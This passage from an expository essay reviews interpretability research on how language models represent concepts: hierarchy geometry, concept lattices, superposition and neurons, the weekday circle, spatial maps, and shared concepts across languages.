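Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) object in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* that the right angles and polytopes would appear almost regardless of what the model had learned. They reran the original code with three changes. First, they replaced animals with emotions and found that joy was nearly at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Next, they made up five categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same right angles and polytopes. Finally, they replaced the trained output vectors with random ones and still found the same geometry.

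Their explanation starts from whitening, which tends to push the output vectors toward right angles with one another. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. After whitening, their vectors can all be at right angles, for instance (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for a. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg, a "lant". With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for bleggs is the average of its members:

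blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The parent is at right angles to the step to the child, although both categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues add up the members instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but their conclusion holds with the average.)

Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model. Random vectors also easily form polytopes, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by the others.

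Some of the geometry survives this objection. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the test on Gemma and added a control in which each child got the wrong parent. The parent vector was nearly perpendicular to the step from parent to child in the true pairs, but far from perpendicular to it in the shuffled pairs. This makes sense because a right angle between two vectors does not imply a right angle between one of them and their difference. If parent and child were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child would be −0.71.

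The control shows that the test can detect a wrong parent, but it does not rule out the blegg problem, because lants really are bleggs. The right angle may reflect only that the words in the child category also belong to the parent category, as they would in any consistent filing system.

The arrangement of the branches is better evidence. Nava and Wyart found that two words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet's tree, and that the effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance. They used the same kind of eigenvector calculation that explains the king and queen parallelogram to work out what this implies for word2vec. For a small tree of organisms, the strongest pattern after a general one should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. At their fitted rate of decay, the eigenvalue is about 2.7 for the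 broad split and 1.8 for each finer one.

This order appeared in word2vec and in Gemma's output vectors, across many parts of WordNet, and the match was much better than with shuffled labels. It held with and without whitening. A table of random vectors could not produce it, because "flower" would be no closer to "tree" than to "fish". Gemma's output vectors therefore carry information about which categories include which others.

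The same calculation also reproduces the right angles between parent and child categories from co-occurrence alone. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the vectors may be useful to the model, but that the geometry is not evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. In the comparison with thought, the vectors therefore meet the requirement of carrying information about the hierarchy, but their geometry does not show whether the model uses it.

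### Concepts as regions

Having a vector for each category does not explain how categories combine. A bird of prey is both a bird and a predator, and someone who understands "and" can combine the two categories without having seen the phrase "bird of prey". Xiong (2026) proposes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that directions can support such combinations if they stand for attributes instead of categories.

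Each attribute has a direction and a threshold. An animal has the attribute if its vector's dot product with the direction reaches the threshold, so each attribute divides the space in two. A concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs each set of objects with the attributes they all share.

Take three attributes, five animals and a threshold of 0.5. Apart from the choice of animals and attributes, which follows Xiong, the numbers are invented:

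| | Flies | Hunts | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Eagle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wolf | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Snake | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Frog | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Adding an attribute makes a concept narrower. For example, the concept "flies" contains the dove and the eagle, and "hunts" contains the eagle, the wolf and the snake, but "flies and hunts" contains only the eagle.

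Combining two concepts with "or" drops the attributes they don't share. Suppose one concept is "flies and hunts" (the eagle) and another is "hunts and swims" (the snake). The smallest concept that covers both is "hunts", which also includes the wolf. The ordinary "or" would exclude the wolf, since it neither flies nor swims. This version is closer to generalizing, as when someone who has seen an eagle and a snake forms the idea of a predator. "Flies" and "hunts" share no attribute, so combining them yields the whole collection, including the frog.

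Mathematicians call an ordering of concepts with these two operations a lattice. Xiong proves that the thresholds always produce a lattice, but so does any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random. The evidence therefore has to come from testing whether real attributes correspond to directions.

Xiong tested this on Llama-3.1, Gemma and Mistral, using WordNet's animals, plants, foods, events and terms for cognition. GPT-4o listed the attributes and labeled which objects had each one. Xiong used these labels to find a direction and a threshold for each attribute. For animals in Gemma, these directions and thresholds achieved an F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, of 83.2%, compared with 45.3% for random directions. Scores for events were lower, at about 71%.

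The attribute scores also helped predict which categories are subcategories of others. Xiong counted A as a kind of B if A scored highly on the attributes that matter most for B. On animals in Llama-3.1, this method had an F1 of 77.1%, compared with 66.7% for a simpler method based on averages and 47.3% for chance.

The results for "and" are harder to interpret. To grade them, Xiong gave the combined concept the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute. A concept strong only on flying and one strong only on hunting would then combine into a concept strong on neither, the opposite of what applying both cuts would produce. The method ranked the correct WordNet answers higher than the two baselines did, but some of its outputs look more like near neighbors than combinations, such as "pony", "stallion" and "foal" for "horse and zebra".

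If a model worked with such regions, it would have something like the reusable parts that the language of thought requires, and moving from "flies and hunts" to "hunts" would be a simple inference. But in these experiments Xiong's program finds the directions, applies the cuts and combines the results. The experiments show that activations contain enough information for the program to do this, but they include no intervention to test whether the model does it too.

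### More concepts than dimensions

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a model that gave every concept its own perpendicular direction would soon run out. According to the superposition hypothesis, models avoid this limit by letting directions overlap slightly, which gives a space with thousands of dimensions room for a vast number of them. Superposition is possible because random vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular, the same fact that counts against the hierarchy results.

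Concepts can interfere with each other when a network encodes more of them than it has neurons, which are numbers it computes between its input and its output. In an example from the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons encode five concepts. Suppose the concepts are arrows of length 1 at equal angles, with "dog" at 0 degrees, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. Each is easy to recognize alone, but "dog" and "heart" add up to an arrow of length 0.62 at 72 degrees, which looks like a weak "apple". The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once.

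Superposition would also explain why single neurons seemed hard to interpret. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding and used sparse autoencoders to look for better ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. For an activation a, it computes a list f of strengths, one for each direction, none of them negative. It then adds up the directions in those proportions. In a common version, training minimizes

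|a − D f|² + p × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The columns of D are the directions, and p is a penalty for using them. The first part rewards an accurate copy of each activation, and the second rewards using few directions to make it. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common.

In the pentagon, the ambiguous arrow can be represented as "apple" at strength 0.62 or as "dog" and "heart" at strength 1 each. The autoencoder uses "apple" because it is penalized for total strength, which is 0.62 for "apple" and 2 for the pair. That is the right guess if concepts rarely occur together, but not if a dog and a heart were both present. The dictionary therefore depends on the researcher's assumptions as well as on the model.

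*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* observes that superposition alone also does not determine where each direction lies, since any set of nearly perpendicular directions would satisfy it. The order of branches that Nava and Wyart found is therefore additional information, because it places related words near one another.

### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups revived the idea of reading neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing how a model reaches an output takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder directions. In October, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for superposition.

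Cammarata's team examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves. The team estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

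Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final version might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on how many weak responses one counts and what one considers a single function.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value. One neuron in Llama-3.1 is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more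 likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also switched neurons off to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact. A model usually needed many, but these generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that adding the neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

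A model can be hard to read as a whole even when its individual neurons are readable. In Goodfire's technical companion *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only one model's most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

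Even if each neuron has a single job, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream can partly overlap. A large model has many more neurons, across all its layers, than its residual stream has dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

The dispute matters to the comparison with thought mainly because it concerns whether these parts belong to the model or to the tool used to find them. A direction found by a sparse autoencoder could be neat partly because of the autoencoder, and skeptics can fairly ask whether the model has any such part. A neuron, however, is part of the model. If it has one describable function, and switching it off changes the output as we would expect from that description, then the model both carries the information and uses it.

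The "John" neuron shows that having a single clear function is only limited evidence that a neuron represents something abstract. The neuron responds to both an evangelist and a password cracker, which share only a name, so it represents the word "John" rather than any particular John. It is therefore less independent of words than a neuron that responded to several names for one person would be.

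The dispute also has little bearing on binding, since lists of active neurons and lists of autoencoder directions can both leave out who did what to whom. Nor does it show whether a model draws conclusions from its categories. To test this, Sakata and colleagues propose a more demanding intervention, which checks whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. If a researcher changed "dog" to "bird" inside a model that reasons with categories, its predictions about feathers and eggs should also change, while its predictions about what all animals share should stay the same.

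## The days of the week arranged in a circle

A single direction suits a quantity that varies from less to more, but the days of the week repeat. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. A circle keeps each day next to both of its neighbors. Several language models arrange the days in a circle, which looks like a small model of the week, but it is less clear whether the language models compute with it.

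### Finding the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts that need more than one direction. A sparse autoencoder is penalized for using several directions at once, so it covers a circle with many directions in the same plane. The researchers therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

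In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the seven days appeared in calendar order around a circle in one group. Other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger and more recent model, also had circles for days and months.

A circle takes up two dimensions, but its two coordinates depend on each other, so they don't represent two separate concepts. If Monday is at (1, 0), for example, a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only Tuesday and Sunday as possibilities. This counts against the strictest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has one direction of its own. The circle still lies in a plane, though, and a model can add a day's position on it to whatever else the activation encodes.

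### Counting days by rotation

Adding days on such a circle means rotating around it. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each later day is another 360/7 degrees around, or about 51.4. Friday is four steps from Monday, at 206 degrees. Five more days add 257 degrees, which makes 463. Subtracting a full turn leaves 103 degrees, two steps from Monday, so five days after Friday is Wednesday.

A network would have to do this with coordinates. Turning a point (x, y) through an angle θ gives

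new x = x cos θ − y sin θ

new y = x sin θ + y cos θ

Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). A turn of 257 degrees has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, so the formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday's position. Small transformers trained only on sums that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, can learn a similar method.

Engels and colleagues gave language models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven intervals. The larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, got 31 and 29 right. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so having the circle is not enough to do the task.

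They then used a probe to find the circle in the activation at the day's name, and replaced that day's point on the circle with another day's. They also set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, in case the model could recover the original day from it. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

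The model therefore uses a position on the circle to identify the day. But seven points in a random order could also identify the seven days, so these edits do not show that the model reaches its answer by rotating around the circle.

### Llama adds first and converts afterwards

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses another method. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February.

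The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. Feucht and colleagues found the part of the residual stream that carries the answer at layer 18, in the last token position. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. Over many such prompts, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, if strange answers such as 114 instead of 14 are counted as correct. It never answered with a month. Copying in the opposite direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced February.

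Rotation around a circle of months would not explain this. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they would share a point on that circle, yet the copied activations led to different numbers. Probes also could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the two inputs.

The two sets of findings are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the month or day named in the prompt and does the addition elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so other models may still add by rotating around the circle.

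Although this result weakens the case for the circle, it strengthens the case for abstraction. The model uses the same 28 neurons at layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. The model can therefore reach much the same internal representation of 14 from numerals or from the name of a month. This shared routine meets the demands for independence from particular words and for use in many tasks better than a circle that holds only months.

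### Why text produces circles

The circle probably comes from the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* builds on the co-occurrence account of word analogies. Its main assumption is that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March would then occur together as often, relative to chance, as June and August.

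The effect is easy to calculate for a week. Suppose that the co-occurrence value is 4 for a day with itself, 3 for days one apart, 2 for days two apart and 1 for days three apart. No two days are further apart than that, because the week wraps around. Each day's row in the table is the same list of numbers, shifted along by one place. Monday's row appears below with two patterns, the cosine and the sine of each day's angle on the circle:

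| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with Monday | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Multiplying Monday's row by the cosine pattern, entry by entry, and adding the results gives about 5.05, which is 5.05 times Monday's cosine of 1. Tuesday's row gives 3.15, which is 5.05 times Tuesday's cosine. The same holds for every day, so the cosine pattern is an eigenvector of the table with an eigenvalue of 5.05. The sine pattern has the same eigenvalue because the table is the same whichever day the circle starts on.

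The largest of the seven eigenvalues is 16, and its pattern is constant, so it does not distinguish the days. The other six form three pairs, at 5.05, about 0.64 and about 0.31. The patterns of the last two pairs go around the circle three times and twice per week, respectively. An embedding scales each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the leading pair places the days on a circle of radius 1.20, and the weaker pairs add circles of radius 0.43 and 0.30. The large circle accounts for 84% of the variation among the seven vectors.

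The symmetry guarantees paired waves whatever the four values are. Calendar order also requires neighboring days to occur together more often than distant ones. If the values were 4, 1, 2 and 3 instead, the strongest pair of waves would still form a circle, but Monday would sit between Thursday and Friday.

*Symmetry in language statistics* tests the theory on months, years and American states, not on weekdays. In Wikipedia, the values for pairs of months depend mainly on the interval between them and fall roughly exponentially as it grows. The predicted circle appears both in word vectors and in activations from Google's Gemma 2, and the next-strongest wave bends it into a saddle. Historical years do not repeat, so they form an open curve. It has kinks around the two world wars, which have unusually many articles.

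The word vector for "May" is out of place among those for the other months because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, if the prompt makes clear that the word names a month, this displacement fades from layer to layer, and the activation comes to represent the month rather than the spelling.

When the researchers set all the values between months to the level of chance, the months still formed a circle in the right order, just as the pattern for "king" and "queen" remained without its most obvious evidence. Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while number words were not. The circle therefore reflects how the seasons affect much of the vocabulary, not just lists of month names.

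### Seven spokes

If the circle represents time, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late Monday. Engels and colleagues found hints of this in Mistral. Adding "very early" moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the curve matters to the model's behavior, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven answers at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, near the output. They drew a second ring through the model's output probabilities, since Thursday and Saturday also get some probability when Friday is the most likely answer. Distances along the two rings had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances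 through the activation space. Moving an activation along its ring changed the answer from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it in a straight line between the same points made the probability jump between days that are not neighbors.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute that the ring is continuous. They built the ring in the same way but moved the activation at layer 2, before most of the model's computation. In prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train", the output now changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days.

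The researchers measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 altered the activation at layer 28, at points all around the ring and also inside and outside it. The effect was weakest in seven regions, each centered on a day and extending outward like a spoke. Changes along the ring had a larger effect between days than at them, by a factor of 3.71 in Llama, 6.68 in Mistral and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. For all directions of change together, the factors were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The spokes are therefore much clearer in Llama and Mistral than in GPT-2 XL, and they appear mostly for changes along the ring.

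Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** In sentences that gave a clock time and a day, the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate late–early direction changed it by between one and two hours.
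- **Uncertainty.** "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" did not produce a point between the two days. As the prompts became less certain, activations moved inward along one day's spoke.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from the web, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

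They attribute the smooth steering at layer 28 to that layer's closeness to the output, where small changes in an activation turn almost directly into small changes in probability. The hour experiment is the most convincing part because it shows that the ring does not affect the predicted time and that another direction does. The sensitivity map is weaker evidence because it partly reflects changes in the scores for the day names, and because low sensitivity may not mark the places where natural activations occur.

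The circular arrangement can still be right if the days form seven clusters, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" are separate concepts with no day between them. But the result does mean that the researchers partly added the smooth curve themselves, much as a line through seven dots on a graph can suggest values that nobody measured. Colors or temperatures would be a fairer test of whether a model can represent a continuum.

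### Maps of places, dates and the sky

Places and dates do vary continuously. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places from Llama-2's activations at their names. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

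As with the Othello board, the probe might be supplying the layout itself. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's center. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by training the probes without one country at a time. The probes did worse on the missing country but much better than chance, and they tended to get its direction right but its exact position wrong. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the model has a layout of its own.

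In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same test with fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. The averaged vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the coordinates. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places with the same name, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model scored about 0.89 on the same places. The clues in the text can be quite indirect. For example, the vectors for names of places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for places further west are closer to those for the names of American universities.

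Knowing only the country would give an R² of about 0.96, so a high R² is weak evidence of a detailed map. Within countries, the probe's predictions for Llama-2 correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every set of vectors were worse than guessing the missing continent's average position.

One of Barenholtz's own controls, however, shows that Llama-2 has some finer geographical information that the word vectors lack. After everything a linear probe could use to identify the country was removed from the model's activations, a new probe ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. The remaining information could still come from richer associations between words.

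Positions in the night sky lie on a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position from a linear fit to all the others, using only the eight directions in which the activations varied most. The fit worked well in six of the seven models, with each model's best R² score between 0.65 and 0.85. Typical errors were as low as 12 to 21 degrees, comparable to the radius of a constellation.

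A flat star chart has to cut the sky somewhere, so some neighboring stars end up at opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of a coordinate that jumps at such a cut, so a sphere fits their data better than a flat chart does. The sphere almost disappeared from the main directions when prompts asked about the stars' age or brightness instead of their nearness.

### Shared structure and what a model does with it

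A street map represents a town partly because distances on the map match distances between the streets. If a model's activations for the days of the week are arranged in the same way as the days, perhaps they represent the week for the same reason.

Similarity of structure alone cannot make the circle a representation of the week, because seven points on a circle match the seven notes of a musical scale just as well as they match the seven days. This circle is connected to the week because the model produces it when processing the names of days, and because text about days shaped it.

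Text statistics reflect the world, as with gender in word vectors. People mention Tuesday near Wednesday because of how the week works. The circle can therefore represent the week even if, as critics can object, it merely mirrors those statistics. Barenholtz's results make a narrower objection hard to avoid. If fixed word vectors contain much of the same structure, finding it in a language model is not evidence of thinking.

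The objection that models don't use the structure has to be settled case by case. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but cannot count days. gpt-oss-120b was the only model in which Berdnikov and Liokumovich could hardly find the sphere, yet it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree when they asked it directly for coordinates. The sphere test allowed no written reasoning, so the model may work out the positions in another way when it can reason in writing. Even the clearest sphere is far less accurate than the coordinates the models can state, and its role remains unknown. For dates, there is at least one intervention, in which Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a single neuron in Llama-2 and changed the decade that the model gave for famous songs, films and books.

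Using a structure should also mean relying on how its points are arranged, not just using them as labels. Someone who plans a shortcut on a map relies on the distances, and would go wrong if the streets were in different places. For the weekday circle, most of the evidence that order matters comes from near the output, where the model also gives some probability to neighboring days. People make similar mistakes. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a finding that people who get the current day wrong usually name the day before or after.

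The circular arrangement plays a larger part in how Llama computes with numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that the model encodes a total as its position on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For "four hours after 18:00" the total is 22, which is two tenths of the way around the circle of ten. Each of the 28 neurons adds a vector to one of these circles, and together the vectors point to the angle of the total. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for the circle of period 2, which separates odd from even, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it. They could also steer answers about months and weekdays by setting the angles to those of a different total, although this took a change ten times stronger than the natural signal.

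## The same concept in different languages, models and brains

Llama encodes 14 in much the same way for months as for plain sums, but all the prompts were in English. A vector comparable to thought should also represent the same concept in other languages. Researchers can test this by taking a concept's vector from some languages and inserting it while a model works in others.

### Putting "mill" in place of "skirt"

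Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, ran this test on EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The method, cross-lingual concept patching, comes from earlier work by Dumas and colleagues. Their illustration uses a mill and a skirt:

1. The researchers ask the model to translate the Spanish "molino" (mill) into English. The prompt gives five other words with their translations, then "molino" and an opening quotation mark for the answer.
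2. They record the activations at the last token of "molino", at a middle layer and at every later one.
3. They do the same for other language pairs, such as Polish to Russian, and average the activations at each layer.
4. They ask the model to translate the Estonian "seelik" (skirt) into French, but replace the activations at the last token of "seelik" with the averages.
5. If the concept is independent of the languages it came from, the model should write "moulin", the French for mill.

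If the inserted vector stood for an English or Russian word, the model would be more likely to write that word or nonsense. To write "moulin", the model has to take the concept from the inserted vector and the output language from the rest of the prompt, which still contains the French examples.

Averaging removes some of what is specific to each language. Suppose one coordinate encodes the concept and another the language, and "mill" is at (5, 2) in the Spanish prompt and (5, −2) in the Polish one. The average is (5, 0), which preserves the concept coordinate and cancels the language coordinate. If the model encoded mills in an unrelated way for each language, it could not use the average to produce the word in any language.

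The full experiment covered 398 nouns in 256 pairs, with translation into English, Russian or Chinese. For translation from French into English, for example, the inserted vector was an average over 42 language pairs that included neither language. Only the complete expected word counted as correct, because words such as "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as often as it translated that concept correctly when asked. This was true at all 26 saved stages of training, the first of which came after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total. The shared space therefore emerges early, although many outputs from the first two stages were gibberish. Körner and colleagues found little sign that the model first builds a separate concept space for each language and merges them later.

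How well each language connects to the shared space changes more during training. Patching helped most when the output was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, which had the smallest share of the training data. The method also worked for translation into English in two larger models. One of them, OLMo-2, was trained on an English collection that contained other languages only by accident.

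### Near misses and false improvements

Native speakers of the output languages judged more of the model's mistakes to be partly right than completely wrong. The partly right answers included "dress" for a skirt, "drink" for liquor and "arrow" for an archer. The inserted vector can therefore carry roughly the right meaning even when it does not lead to the right word. The model often failed on rare nouns, and almost never produced some of them correctly.

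Patching sometimes gave better results than ordinary translation for reasons unrelated to skill at translating. The French "avocat" can mean an attorney or an avocado. The model wrote "avocado" without the patch and "attorney", the expected answer, with it. Most other languages use different words for the two, so the average represents only the attorney. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" unchanged into English without the patch but wrote "tower" with it.

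These cases are evidence against using the patch to improve translation, but they are informative about abstraction because the averaged vector reflects a meaning that several languages share rather than a French spelling. The experiment shows that activations for one concept in different languages have a common part that the model can use. However, the researchers did the averaging, and a single activation for "molino" may still contain a good deal of information specific to Spanish.

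Single nouns are also an easy case. Negation is harder, since it reverses whether a sentence is true and languages express it very differently. French, for example, puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added the average difference to the activations for other sentences while six models translated them.

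Adding a direction derived from English sentences turned affirmative sentences into negative ones in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the source language. Subtracting it removed negation in 77% to 99% of cases. A translation counted as a success only if it stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content. Random directions almost never worked. In 44 cases, the models had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling" instead of "not". Subtracting the direction still reversed the meaning in 68% of these. The direction therefore encodes something closer to negation itself than to the English word "not".

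### Whether the shared space is really English

Most models learn mainly from English, so a vector that looks language-neutral could actually represent an English word. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for such words with a tool called the logit lens. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix that normally turns the final activation into word scores. The word with the highest score is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

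When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" did not first appear in English. In Chinese, where shared spelling cannot explain the result, an English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words that Gemma-2 generated and 41% of those generated by Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages.

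Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals while the models wrote in languages other than English. Steering vectors made from English sentences worked best, even compared with vectors made from sentences in the output language. In a fully language-neutral space, the language of the sentences should make little difference.

But the logit lens always returns some word, so it will assign a language even to a vector that has none. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with a probe that measures which language's usual activations a vector most resembles. On the same activations, the probe found less English and more of the languages in the task. The two methods differed most on models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that neither method directly reveals an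 inner working language.

The steering results do not depend on the lens, so they need a different explanation. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) suggests that the concept space itself may lean towards English, even if the model never translates its input into English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites a finding that shared representations are largely independent of the mix of languages in the training data, which is evidence that this lean is not a complete explanation.

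Körner and colleagues also inserted activations from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If concepts had to pass through English, these activations should have worked best whatever the output language. They worked best at first when the output was English. For Russian and Chinese output, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse, even though half of EuroLLM's training data was English for most of its training.

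Overall, the evidence favors a shared space that leans towards English, to a degree that varies by model. This lean reduces the vectors' independence from language, but much less than translating everything into English would.

### How context moves a concept in different models

A model may use the same vector for a concept in several languages, but another model will use different numbers for that concept. The concepts could still be related in the same way in both models, much as two people can both think of a cello as more similar to a violin than to a hammer.

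*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares 23 models from six families. The researchers put the same words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into prompts about properties such as what a thing looks or feels like, the situations it occurs in, or the feelings it evokes. A word's contextual shift is the difference between its activation in a property prompt and its activation in the neutral prompt.

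Context shifted words in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the shifts. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less. These patterns are fairly weak, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude, but they appeared in models from different companies.

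To test whether the models share the pattern of shifts, Hu and colleagues used one model to predict what context would do to words in another. They set aside a fifth of about 1,000 words. For each of these words w, they calculated

predicted shift of w in model B = Σ s(w, v) × (shift of v in B) / Σ |s(w, v)|

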